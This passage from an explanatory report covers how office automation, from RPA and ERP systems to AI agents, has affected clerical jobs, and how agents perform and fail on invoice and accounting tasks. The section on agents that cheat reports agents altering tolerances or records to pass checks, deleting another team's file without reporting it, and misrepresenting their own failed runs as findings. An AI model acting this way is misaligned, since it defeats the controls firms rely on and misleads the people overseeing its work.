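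Some of the 1.5 million hours went to preventing rework and some to meeting a surge in demand. For most of the hours, there is no public record of what the employees did instead.

### Japan's three largest banks

In 2017 Japan's three largest banking groups, Mitsubishi UFJ, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho, set out plans to remove work equal to about 33,000 full-time jobs. The figure measures the amount of work, not planned dismissals.

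The clearest later figure is from Mizuho, which cut about 10,000 administrative roles through digitalisation over the decade to fiscal 2025, according to FStech's *Mizuho to replace 5,000 administrative roles with AI*. It now has about 15,000 clerical staff in Japan. If both figures cover the same kinds of job, Mizuho had about 25,000 such staff at the start of the decade and has cut the number by 40%.

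That would be a large fall in clerical employment at one employer. Digitalisation also includes new core systems and online banking, which lets customers enter their own data, so the figure doesn't measure RPA's effect. It also doesn't show how many of the 10,000 roles ended with someone leaving the bank and how many with a move to another department.

Comparable figures for clerical staff at the other two groups are hard to find. Total headcount is a poor substitute, since a bank that buys a foreign lender can grow while its clerical departments in Japan shrink. The 33,000 figure therefore remains a plan, though Mizuho appears to have carried out a substantial part of it.

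In 2026 Mizuho announced a second plan, this time to use AI to replace work equal to 5,000 administrative roles over ten years. The systems would check documents and enter data at the centres that handle account openings, money transfers and customer information. The earlier robots were bad at reading varied documents. Mizuho plans to spend up to ¥100 billion, about $640 million, on AI systems over three years. If it spent the full amount on replacing the 5,000 roles, that would be about $128,000 per role.

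Mizuho says the plan "is not a headcount reduction" and that it will retrain the affected staff and move them to jobs such as selling investments. But the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun reported that the bank aims to cut its administrative headcount by up to a third through redeployment, attrition and reduced hiring. Both accounts can be true, because if 3,000 clerks move to sales and 2,000 retire without being replaced, nobody loses a job, but the bank has 2,000 fewer positions unless it hires more people elsewhere. People who would have applied for clerical jobs at Mizuho would then find fewer openings.

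Japan's experience may also understate the job losses that robotic process automation could cause elsewhere. Japan has a shortage of workers, so its banks have more reason than most to keep clerks and give them other work.

### Outsourcing and the missing causal evidence

Clerks at outsourcing companies are more exposed to job loss than those at Mizuho. Clients pay their employers to carry out a process, and may stop when software can do it.

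The providers did not always welcome RPA. O2 asked its provider in India to automate the work and offered to share the savings. The provider considered this for six months and declined. O2 paid it largely by the hour, so each hour a robot saved would have reduced the provider's income. O2 then automated the work without the provider.

The energy company also automated some processes that a provider had run in India, which made up 5% to 10% of the company's back-office volume. It moved this work to robots in its home country because they were cheaper than the offshore staff. Lacity and colleagues point out that the work's return created no new jobs there. Xchanging, an outsourcing company, automated its offshore processes and kept them offshore.

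Lacity and colleagues also report that Wipro, then India's third-largest outsourcing company, said in April 2015 that it expected automation to reduce its workforce by about 47,000 in three years. Wipro's later headcount alone could not confirm or refute this forecast, because the company could have kept growing by winning new clients even if automation saved the work of 47,000 people. Similarly, total outsourcing employment in India or the Philippines cannot alone show the effect of automation, because it also depends on how much work foreign companies send there.

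No econometric study appears to isolate the effect of RPA on employment, either in the firms that bought it or among their contractors. The case studies have no comparison group, and the US government's totals count hours instead of people. Mizuho's figure counts roles but combines the effect of RPA with that of everything else the bank changed.

The missing study would not be especially hard to design. Firms usually automate one process at a time, so a researcher could compare the number of staff on each process before and after automation, using processes automated later as a control. The researcher would have to include the contractor's staff and track people who moved to other work. O2's provider already recorded how long every process took, but such records belong to the companies, which have little reason to release them.

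## What happened to clerical occupations as a whole

In the United States, office and administrative support jobs rose from under 12% of employment in 1950 to about 17% in 1980. By 2019 their share had fallen back to its 1950s level, according to NBER's *Computerization’s Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* (2022). The latest official count, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), is 17.8 million office support jobs out of 155.5 million in May 2025, or 11.4%. The bureau's figure for a year earlier was 11.8%.

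Office support's share of US employment has fallen by about a third since 1980, but the number of office support jobs has hardly changed. About 99 million people in the US had jobs in 1980, and 17% of them, or about 17 million, worked in office support. If that share had held, there would have been about 26 million office support jobs in 2025. On balance, the shortfall is mostly jobs that employers never created as the rest of the economy grew, although some office support occupations shrank a great deal.

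The fall also began before ERP systems were common, and decades before RPA. It started when offices were buying personal computers. The share of secretaries who used a computer at work rose from 46% in 1984 to 77% in 1989.

Office support is a broad group that includes mail carriers, receptionists and hotel desk clerks. Forked Lightning's *The Past, Present, and Future of Office Work* uses a narrower definition that covers financial clerks, secretaries, typists and other back-office staff. The share of workers in these jobs fell from 12.7% in 1980 to 6.8% in 2022.

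### Data entry, bookkeeping, payroll and order clerks

The four occupations whose work is closest to clerical data transfer had about 1.7 million jobs in May 2025, a tenth of all office support jobs. The projections are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines*.

| Occupation | Jobs, May 2025 | Projected change, 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,373,680 | −5.6% |
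| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 153,140 | −15.9% |
| Data entry keyers | 127,080 | −25.5% |
| Order clerks | 75,200 | −17.5% |

Data entry keyers have the most detailed history, with two series of employment figures. One comes from a survey of employers, reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and its editions for May 2007, May 2011 and May 2021. The other, FRED's *Employed full time*, comes from a survey of households. It gives higher numbers even though it counts only full-time employees, probably because people describe their own jobs differently from how employers classify them.

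| Year | Data entry keyers, employer survey | Full-time data entry keyers, household survey |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | – | 514,000 |
| 2002 | 376,970 | 435,000 |
| 2007 | 286,540 | 381,000 |
| 2011 | 211,200 | 280,000 |
| 2015 | – | 223,000 |
| 2021 | 147,170 | 195,000 |
| 2025 | 127,080 | 180,000 |

Both series fell by about two-thirds, and both fell more slowly in later years. If RPA became common in large firms around 2015, the number of full-time keyers fell by 5.4% a year before RPA and 2.1% a year after it. The 2008–09 recession explains only part of the difference, because the number was already falling by 4.2% a year from 2000 to 2007.

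RPA may still have had an effect. The easiest typing had probably gone by 2015, so the decline might have slowed even more without RPA. Robots also took over work from people with other job titles, and from contractors' staff abroad, as at O2. But about 87% of the fall in full-time keyers since 2000 came before 2015, when few American firms had robots that could have caused it.

Bookkeeping clerks show no such slowdown. The New Mexico Department of Workforce Solutions published a national figure of 1,566,960 in 2017, and the number has since fallen by 12%, or roughly 1.5% a year. Autor and Thompson's figures for accounting clerks, a similar occupation, imply a fall of about 1% a year between 1980 and 2018. Changes in definition could explain a difference this small.

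The projections for 2035 are weak evidence about AI agents, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes in its *Employment Projections* (2026) that technology will progress much as it has in the past. It warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress becomes much faster. Its projections have missed large falls before. Michael Handel's 2022 article for the Bureau compares its projections for 2008–18 with what happened. The number of reservation and ticket agents fell by 21%, when the Bureau had expected a rise of 8%, and the number of telemarketers fell by 51%, when it had expected a fall of 11%.

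### Breaks in the series

The government revised its classification of occupations for data collected from 2010, and again from 2019. The second revision moved stockers and order fillers, who mostly handle goods, out of office support. There were about 2.1 million of them in 2018. This change accounts for about half of the 4.3 million drop in office support jobs between the New Mexico publication, which counted 22.0 million, and May 2025, when there were 17.8 million.

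The employer survey is also slow to show sudden changes. Each estimate combines responses collected over three years, so the count for May 2025 includes some answers from November 2022.

### What office software did to local labour markets

The best causal evidence comes from *Computerization of White Collar Jobs* (Dillender and Forsythe, 2022), which used more than 8 million advertisements for office support jobs from 2007 and 2010–16. Burning Glass Technologies gathered the advertisements from about 40,000 job boards and company websites.

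The researchers measured software adoption by counting the types of software each advertisement asked for. They started from a Labor Department database of the software used in each occupation and matched 821 names, such as Excel, to phrases in the advertisements.

When an employer asked for more software in advertisements for the same job title at the same location, it also tended to ask for more education and experience. It added tasks from accounting, law and personnel work but did not drop typing or data entry, perhaps because an online advertisement has room to list even tasks that now take very little time. Forsythe told the University of Illinois News Bureau that offices once full of secretaries now had "one or two people" covering the same tasks and using Excel and QuickBooks as well.

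The second part of the study asks what happened to jobs and pay in each commuting zone, a group of counties within which people travel to work. A booming area, like the growing firms in the Chilean study, might buy more software and hire more people at the same time. Dillender and Forsythe therefore used an instrument, a variable that predicts software use in an area without depending on the area's current economy:

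Z(g,t) = Σₒ [ Σᵢ s(g,i) · q(i,o) ] · T(o,t)

s(g,i) is the share of area *g*'s workers who were in industry *i* in 2000, and q(i,o) is the share of that industry's national workforce in occupation *o*. T(o,t) is the average number of software types in advertisements for that occupation outside area *g* in year *t*.

Suppose insurers employed 10% of an area's workers in 2000, and 5% of insurance workers nationally were bookkeepers. Insurance then adds half a percentage point to the area's predicted share of bookkeepers. If employers elsewhere start asking for more software in advertisements for bookkeepers, predicted software use rises more in this area than in a farming area with few bookkeepers. Because computers were already common in 2000, Dillender and Forsythe repeated the analysis using each area's mix of industries in 1970.

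They report effects for an increase of one standard deviation in software use, based on how much areas differed in 2007.

| Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Office support share of local employment | down 0.9 to 1.1 percentage points |
| Graduates' share of office support jobs | up 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points |
| Pay of graduates in office support | up 3.4% to 3.8% |
| Pay of non-graduates in office support | down 1.8%, which could be chance |
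| Share of all working-age people with a job | up by just over 1 percentage point |

Office support made up about 13% of employment, so the first row shows a loss of roughly one office job in 13. New jobs elsewhere in the local economy more than made up for this loss, but they went mostly to female graduates. The share of female graduates who had jobs rose by 2.2 percentage points, while other groups saw almost no change. Pay fell most for women without degrees, by about 5%, compared with about 3% for men without degrees and 2.3% for men with them.

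Dillender and Forsythe's explanation is that women who would once have become clerks competed for other jobs that didn't require a degree, such as food preparation and health care support. Pay in mostly female occupations with few graduates fell by 6%. Employment grew most in mostly female white-collar occupations, and it also grew in computer occupations.

The evidence for the loss of office jobs is stronger than the evidence for the gain in total employment. The areas with the highest predicted software use were larger and growing faster than others, so employment there might have risen anyway. When Dillender and Forsythe left out areas with more than a million people, the effect on office jobs remained, but the gain in total employment shrank and was no longer statistically significant. A comparison between areas also cannot rule out that some of that gain came at the expense of other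 areas.

The study also cannot show how much of the national decline software caused, because it removes changes that happened everywhere in the same year. Those would include much of the effect of a program that every office bought.

Dillender and Forsythe expected office support to remain an important source of jobs because the work had come to include more tasks that were hard to automate. They wrote this before ChatGPT was released, so their prediction is less reassuring now.

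### Other explanations for the decline

Clerical jobs can disappear from US statistics without software doing the clerks' work, most clearly when companies move the work abroad. Data entry is easy to offshore because the person typing needs only an image of the document. US statistics don't count data entry workers abroad, so it is hard to say how many jobs moved. But offshoring doesn't always shrink an occupation. According to Handel, the number of customer service representatives in the US grew by 32% between 2008 and 2018 even as companies moved more of this work abroad.

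Managers also began typing for themselves, which explains the decline of typists and secretaries well but that of bookkeepers less well, since few managers keep their own ledgers. TechInformed reports that the Bureau expects the number of word processors and typists to fall by 34% by 2035, partly because other staff do the work and partly because of automation. None of these figures count the time managers spend typing as clerical work, so the fall in clerical jobs overstates the labour saved.

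Customers also took over some of the typing. Websites replaced many of the functions of ticket agents, whose number fell by 36% between 1999 and 2009. Airline passengers who book online enter the names and card numbers that an agent would otherwise have typed. Order clerks and bank tellers probably lost work in the same way.

Finally, clerks had less paper to handle. A clerk can search a digital file by name or date, and several people can use it at once. In May 2025 the US had only 73,440 file clerks. At the Federal Reserve's cheque service, jobs disappeared quickly once cheques stopped arriving on paper.

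All four explanations are probably right for some occupations, but they overlap with the effects of the technologies. A customer's order on a website saves a clerk's time only if middleware or an API passes it to the firm's order system. When a buyer enters an order once in an ERP system, some of the accounts clerk's typing is automated and some moves to the buyer.

### Why middleware, ERP and RPA have no separate shares

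The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes reasons for expected changes in each occupation, such as outsourcing, substitution by other workers and higher productivity, but not how much each one contributes. According to TechInformed, the bureau attributes the expected change in data entry to a mixture of AI, mobile data capture and optical character recognition. Handel notes that the sizes of technologies' effects on occupations "are not well understood".

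Better data would help, but only to a limited extent. Job advertisements are a poor guide to which firms use middleware and RPA, because clerks don't need to know how to use software that runs unattended. They are a better guide to which firms want Excel skills. Researchers would need records of which firms installed each technology and when, along with the staff numbers missing from the ERP and RPA studies.

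Even with perfect records, there might be no single correct figure for each technology's share of the job losses. Suppose a firm has ten accounts clerks. EDI alone would eliminate two posts and an ERP system alone would eliminate three, but together they would eliminate seven, because the ERP system can process an invoice without any typing only if the invoice arrives as data. If the firm installs EDI first, EDI seems to eliminate two posts and ERP five. If it installs ERP first, ERP seems to eliminate three and EDI four. RPA complicates this further, because firms often use it for work that EDI and ERP did not automate.

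The decline began around 1980, too early for RPA or packaged ERP systems to have started it, although both may have helped it continue.

### Small effects in companies, large effects over decades

The case studies mostly describe firms that dismissed few or no clerks, yet the number of data entry keyers fell by 66% between 2002 and 2025. Both can be true because the fall averages about 4.6% a year. A department of 22 keyers would shrink at that rate if one person left in the first year and the firm didn't hire a replacement. A researcher who visited for that year would probably report that nobody had lost a job because of the software.

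Employers could make the projected cuts in office support jobs by not replacing roughly 4% of the people who leave these occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the group to lose 752,100 jobs between 2025 and 2035, or about 75,000 a year. Over the same period, it expects about 1.7 million openings a year as people leave these occupations permanently.

Unemployment figures also suggest that much of the long decline in clerical jobs came through attrition. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported that 4.0% of US office support workers were unemployed in June 2026, up from 3.6% a year earlier but still below the overall rate. The rate would probably be higher if the decline had come mainly through layoffs.

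Attrition inside surviving departments is only part of the total, however. Imagine 100 firms with ten accounts clerks each, followed over 20 years:

- Sixty firms keep their departments but don't replace three of the ten clerks, which leaves 420 jobs.
- Twenty firms close their departments and pay an outside provider, which needs three clerks for each firm's work. That leaves 60.
- Twenty firms go out of business. The firms that take their place have modern systems from the start and hire four clerks each, which makes 80.

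The number of clerks fell from 1,000 to 560. Only 180 of the 440 lost jobs were in departments that a researcher could have observed before and after the software arrived, and each of those departments lost three people in 20 years. The new firms never employed the extra clerks, so they did not automate anyone's job.

The numbers in this example are invented, but real case studies leave out the same things. Researchers usually study firms that still have the department and are willing to talk about it. They rarely study firms that closed, or account for the clerical jobs that new competitors never created.

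## How AI agents carry out office processes

When 38 chairs arrive instead of 40, the earlier technologies can detect the difference, but a clerk has to find out why. An AI agent can do part of that work, because nobody has to specify each step in advance.

An agent is a language model running in a loop. A program called a harness sends the model the task and a list of tools, such as tools for searching a mailbox or looking up an order. The model replies with a request to use a tool. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool.

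*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test models on bookkeeping. Each model had 91 tools for working with files, spreadsheets, PDFs, email, program code and accounting software.

### One disputed invoice

Suppose the firm that ordered the chairs gives an agent access to its accounts mailbox and to its purchasing, warehouse and accounting systems. The supplier emails the invoice for £3,600 as a PDF.

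| Step | What the agent does | What the earlier technologies need |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Picks out the supplier, order number, quantity and total from the email and PDF | EDI needs the supplier to send the invoice as data. An ERP system or a basic RPA robot needs a clerk to type it in. |
| Plan | Writes a short plan: find the order, find the receipt, compare them | Someone fixes the order of the steps beforehand. |
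| Look up | Requests the two records through APIs, or opens them on screen | Middleware needs an interface to each system and a map of its fields. An RPA robot needs a script for each screen. An ERP system already holds both records. |
| Compare | Finds that the invoice is £180 too high | An ERP system or RPA robot needs only a rule, such as a 2% tolerance. |
| Investigate | Searches the mailbox and finds the supplier's delivery note, which lists 38 chairs | A clerk |
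| Reply | Drafts an email asking for a credit note for £180 | A clerk, or a standard letter that a clerk selects |
| Get approval | Sends the draft and the delivery note to a manager | An ERP system can pass a case to a manager, but a clerk has to prepare it. |
| Post and log | Enters the credit note when it arrives and schedules a payment of £3,420, while the harness records each action | An ERP system needs a clerk to enter the credit note, unless it arrives as data. An RPA robot needs it in a fixed format. |

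The main novelty is that the agent investigates. If the mailbox had contained a message saying that two more chairs were coming on a second lorry, the agent could have held the invoice instead of asking for a credit note. A script can do that only if its author anticipated a second delivery.

In the earlier formula, better reading raises *a*, the share of cases that the firm can send to software, and better investigation lowers *x*, the share that come back to clerks. However, an agent can only search what somebody has recorded. If the delivery note lists 40 chairs, either the supplier or the warehouse miscounted. The agent can email the warehouse to ask, but a person has to count the chairs.

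Agents can often reach the same record through either an API or the screens people use. *Anchor* (2026) describes ERP-Bench, a set of 300 order, stock and manufacturing tasks that an agent can do through the API or web screens of Odoo, a widely used ERP system. *Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI designed its model GPT-6 Astra to navigate software much as a person does, so that developers don't have to build an API integration for every application.

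Unlike an RPA robot, an agent interprets the screen each time, so it has a good chance of finding a button that has moved. Using an API, where one exists, is usually still better because the agent receives a quantity as a number and doesn't have to read it from a screenshot.

### Why firms keep scripts, APIs and ERP controls

RTInsights' *RPA vs. AI Automation* (2025) recommends that an agent evaluate a request and decide what should happen, and that an RPA robot then carry out the approved action in an old billing or ERP system. An agent could in principle do every step itself, but dividing the work lets a firm keep the robots it has already paid for.

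A script is also more predictable than an agent. A script that posts 1,000 invoices correctly will probably post the next 1,000 correctly too, if the invoice format and the screens stay the same. An agent might take different steps in two identical cases. That flexibility is useful for finding missing chairs, but the firm gains nothing from it when the only task left is to enter £3,420 in the right box.

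ERP controls also catch some of an agent's mistakes. If the agent misreads the warehouse receipt as showing 40 chairs and tries to pay £3,600, the ERP system still has 38 on record and blocks the payment. Some designs add further controls where money leaves the firm. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such designs, lists FinRobot-ERP, which coordinates several specialised agents and puts controls around important transactions. FinRobot-ERP's case studies are wire transfers and employees' expense claims.

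A harness can have its own controls. Benchek and colleagues built a second harness with the finance software company Ramp to mirror the one Ramp uses internally. It blocks identical repeat tool requests, which stops the agent from looping, and checks that each request is valid before running it. It lets several agents read records at once but makes them write one at a time, so two agents can't make conflicting changes.

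These controls raised the models' accounting scores by an average of only 1.2 percentage points, and most of that gain came from one model. The controls may still prevent damage in a real accounts department, but the scores did not measure this.

### How errors accumulate

If every step of a process must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of completing *n* steps is:

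P = pⁿ

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, it will complete a 20-step process without error about 82% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to about 98%. A small improvement in each step can therefore reduce failures from nearly one case in five to one in 50.

Checking helps in much the same way. Suppose a check after each step catches a share *d* of the mistakes, and the agent then tries that step once more. The chance of getting the step right becomes:

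p + (1 − p)·d·p

If *p* is 99% and *d* is 90%, each step succeeds about 99.9% of the time and all 20 steps succeed about 98% of the time. But the check missed over 90% of the remaining errors, because retrying removes most of the errors the firm would have known about and few of the others.

The calculation also assumes that a second attempt is independent of the first. This is reasonable if the agent misread a blurred figure, but less so if it misunderstood the firm's rules, because it may well misunderstand them again. Benchek and colleagues ran nine models eight times on each of 160 tasks. Muse Spark 1.1 got the most tasks fully right at least once, at 21.5%, while no model got more than 2.6% right all eight times. So retrying can help a great deal if there is a way to tell the right answer from the wrong ones. But on 58% of the tasks, no model produced a fully correct answer in any run,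 and a few more attempts would probably not have helped.

A good check of an agent's work uses information that doesn't come from the agent, such as the ERP system's matching of records or a ledger that has to balance. Having the same model reread its work is cheaper but more likely to repeat a misinterpretation.

### The cost of an error that nobody reports

The firm in the earlier example sends 60,000 invoices a month to software. Suppose an agent gets 1% of them, or 600, wrong. If it reports all 600 as exceptions and a clerk spends 12 minutes on each, the work takes 120 hours and costs £2,400 at £20 an hour. If it reports none of them and each one is a £180 overpayment, the firm loses £108,000, less whatever it later recovers.

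To find the errors, the firm would have to check all 60,000 invoices, because it doesn't know which ones are wrong. At one minute each, this takes 1,000 hours and costs £20,000. An agent that returned 10% of its invoices to clerks and got the rest right would cost about the same, at £24,000, so it could be worth as much as an agent that completes more invoices but makes errors.

Current agents make mistakes without reporting them. In one of Benchek and colleagues' tasks, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted money. In another, Muse Spark 1.1 checked a law firm's accounts and reported that the ledger needed no adjustment. It missed $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees recorded in the wrong account because it never opened the document that explained how to treat them.

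The three best models rarely had trouble with the software. None of the 74 failures that the researchers classified came from misusing a tool. Most came from faulty reasoning about records that the model had found.

In a research example from *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A supervisor who read only the conclusion would have had little reason to suspect that the set-up had caused them.

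### Test results in late 2026

Published tests give very different impressions of how well agents do office work. OSWorld measures how well a model operates an ordinary desktop computer. The website Future Humanism reports how well people did on one version of the test, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores on a newer one.

*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes how Mercor hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of the tasks in APEX-Accounting, a benchmark it created with Ramp. Hong and colleagues used work that the research organisation Epoch AI does regularly, such as planning projects and designing graphics. Vals AI's *Finance Agent* covers the research that financial analysts do.

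| Test | Leading model's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified, March 2026 | 75% (GPT-5.4) | 72.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0, September 2026 | 72.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | Not given |
| APEX-Accounting, July 2026 | 56.4% (Claude Fable 5) | Not given |
| Simplified accounting tasks, October 2026 | 100% (Claude Opus 5) | 37% on average |
| Epoch AI's own work, October 2026 | 65% (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) | 100% is the standard for staff |
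| Finance Agent, November 2026 | 69.5% (Claude Fable 5.2) | Not given |

The two accounting studies used different tasks, which may explain why their results appear to conflict. In the July study, Benchek and colleagues deliberately chose hard tasks, on which three earlier models had done badly. A typical task required seven or eight files, some containing contradictions that the researchers had planted. Mercor's October tasks were shorter and more clearly defined, and it also used a newer model. Processing an ordinary supplier's invoice is probably more like the October tasks, while resolving an unusual dispute is probably more like the July ones.

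Claude Opus 5 got all 20 of its attempts right, each in under ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. This is impressive, but it covers only four tasks, and the accountants' score of 37% is surprisingly low for qualified people. They may have been unused to the format, or the marking may have been stricter than a manager's. In their own firms they would also know the suppliers and could ask a colleague. Benchek and colleagues left out tasks that require a person's input, so their test doesn't measure whether a model asks questions when it needs to.

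According to the software vendor Powerdrill, GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld includes partial credit for unfinished tasks, so the model may have fully completed fewer than that. The human score comes from the older version of OSWorld and isn't a fair comparison for the newer one. Speed improved more clearly than accuracy. GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7%.

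Epoch AI's test comes closest to measuring whether a manager would accept the work. The models fell short in every category, even though the best ones met about two-thirds of the requirements. Hong and colleagues point out that someone still has to find and fix each mistake. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including those two, and none met the standard for staff. But the researchers had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch AI now partly automates its chart-making.

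These tasks involve more taste and judgement than invoices do, and the models did better on clearly defined work. A study summarised in *kw-bench* (2026) found a similar pattern when it gave an agent an ERP system. The agent succeeded at simple tasks without special tools, but as tasks grew more complex, it increasingly ignored constraints and was overconfident.

Tests of this kind go out of date quickly. In January 2026, *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) reported a best score of 24.0% on a test of work done by bankers, consultants and lawyers. By late September, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%. Mercor had revised the test in between, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the revision probably doesn't explain most of the gain.

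### Agents that cheat

An agent may also complete a task in a way that defeats its purpose. If told to clear a list of blocked invoices, it could raise the tolerance from 2% to 6% or change the warehouse record from 38 chairs to 40. Either change would get the disputed invoice past the ERP system's check.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

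The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

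A firm can't apply these rates directly to its invoices. The scenarios presumably gave each agent an opportunity to cheat, but an agent has little reason to cheat on a clean invoice. Invoices with exceptions are more like the scenarios, because the honest way to process them is often slow or blocked.

Suppose the firm's agent handles 6,000 exceptions a month and the rates carry over. Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat on almost 3,800 of them, so the firm would do better to keep its clerks than to use that model. GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat on 48. A supervisor who carefully checked 300 of its exceptions at random would have about a 91% chance of finding at least one case, but would find only two or three on average. Spot checks are therefore a reasonable way to learn that a model cheats, but they would do little to stop it.

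Restricting what the agent can change works better. If it can read the warehouse record but not edit it, and has no access to the tolerance, neither trick is possible. ERP controls protect the firm only if the agent can't alter the records and rules they depend on.

### What an agent costs to run

AI companies charge for tokens, which are words or parts of words. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The harness sends the whole text back to the model at every turn, so an agent reads the same material many times.

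Suppose an agent takes 20 turns to process an invoice, and each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the text the model reads. The model reads 1,000 tokens on the first turn and 20,000 on the last, or 210,000 in all, which costs $1.68. Writing 400 tokens per turn adds $0.32, bringing the total to $2.00. Discounts for text the model has already processed could lower the bill.

If a dollar is worth 75p, the agent costs £1.50 per invoice, and a minute of a clerk's time to approve the result adds 33p. The total is £1.83, compared with £2 for a clerk who takes six minutes to process a clean invoice by hand, so the firm saves only 17p. If a disputed invoice takes a clerk half an hour, which costs £10, the same agent saves more than £8.

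An RPA robot is cheaper still for cases that it can handle. The energy company's 300 robots each processed about 40,000 cases a year. Willcocks and colleagues put the cost of a robot at $13,000 a year, which works out to about 33 cents per case before maintenance. These figures come from different years and possibly different products, but the lower cost may be a reason for a firm to send clean invoices to a robot and disputed ones to an agent.

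The choice of model can matter as much as the task. When Benchek and colleagues allowed up to $50 per task, Claude Fable 5 spent $32.36 on average and Muse Spark 1.1 spent $5.25, yet their scores were within four percentage points of each other. With a $1 limit, Muse Spark 1.1 met 47.2% of the criteria. Claude Fable 5 met 11.8%, because it often reached the limit before finishing.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score with AI falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, and two years later the decline slows to about fivefold a year.

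Their five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, so the price of office work may fall at a different rate. If it also fell 13-fold in a year, the model's cost per invoice would drop from £1.50 to about 12p, but the minute the clerk spends approving it would still cost 33p. The total would fall only about fourfold, from £1.83 to 45p, and approval would make up three-quarters of it. The firm would then save much more by using fewer people for the check than from further price cuts.

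### Access, data, audit and liability

According to OpenAI, a company usually has to organize its data, change its processes and connect its software before AI is of much use to it. In a second article titled *GPT-6 Astra*, written for business customers, OpenAI claims that the model "changes that". This is plausible for connecting software, since the model can operate software through its screens, but less plausible for organizing data or changing processes. A few weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) that it was still researching how to teach models to understand a firm's business rules and verify their own work.

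Setting an agent's access rights takes work because firms usually give clerks fairly broad access and rely on their judgement. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) tests agents with similarly broad access in a simulated company with ten systems, including customer records, personnel and chat. The agents can use every operation in those systems, even deletion, and in many tasks they learn which data is confidential only from written instructions. An agent can disregard instructions, so the firm has to enforce limits through permissions. Someone has to go through each system, decide which records the agent may read and which it may change, and revise the list when the work changes.

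Poor data causes problems for agents, as it does for middleware. The ERP system in the study that *kw-bench* summarises was clean and well documented, but many real ones are neither. If a supplier has two accounts under slightly different names, an experienced clerk may know which one is out of date, but an agent can find out only if somebody wrote it down. A firm that wants to rely on agents may have to record a great deal that only its clerks know, and it needs their help to do so.

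The harness's log is useful to auditors because it shows which records the agent opened and what it changed. The agent's explanation of its reasons is weaker evidence. In the law firm task, Muse Spark 1.1 wrote in its summary that the balances agreed, which was true but irrelevant. A firm also has to repeat its tests when it switches to a new model, because the new model may treat an unusual invoice differently.

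*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) lists accuracy, reorganisation and new risks as reasons why large companies have been slow to build AI deeply into their processes. It notes that the risks extend to business partners, who depend on the results being right. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, the firm usually still owes the right one. Its contract with the software vendor might cover some of the loss, but the firm would have to find the mistake first.

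Requiring a manager to approve each payment gives the firm someone to hold responsible. A manager who spends one minute on each invoice could approve more than 400 in a working day, but would hardly have time to open the delivery notes.

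## What companies using AI agents have done with their staff

A Dutch insurance company used to pay 15 contractors in Bulgaria to sort its claims email. They checked whether each message was about a new or existing claim and made sure that the details and attachments reached the right databases. AI agents now do this work, and the company dismissed all 15 contractors. *AI agents are here* (Kahn, 2025) attributes this account to Craig Le Clair, an analyst at the research firm Forrester.

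This work was almost purely clerical data transfer. A basic RPA robot could have copied the details once somebody had found them, but it couldn't have read the emails. The case is hard to check because Le Clair, who had written a book about the coming spread of such software, didn't name the insurer. There is also no figure for how many emails the agents misfile. If the insurer's own staff in the Netherlands now deal with those, some of the work has moved to them instead of disappearing.

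Kahn added in April 2025 that such cases may be the exception, and agents have improved a great deal since then. The case is therefore better evidence of what a firm may do once software can handle a task than of how many tasks software can handle now.

### Why contractors go first

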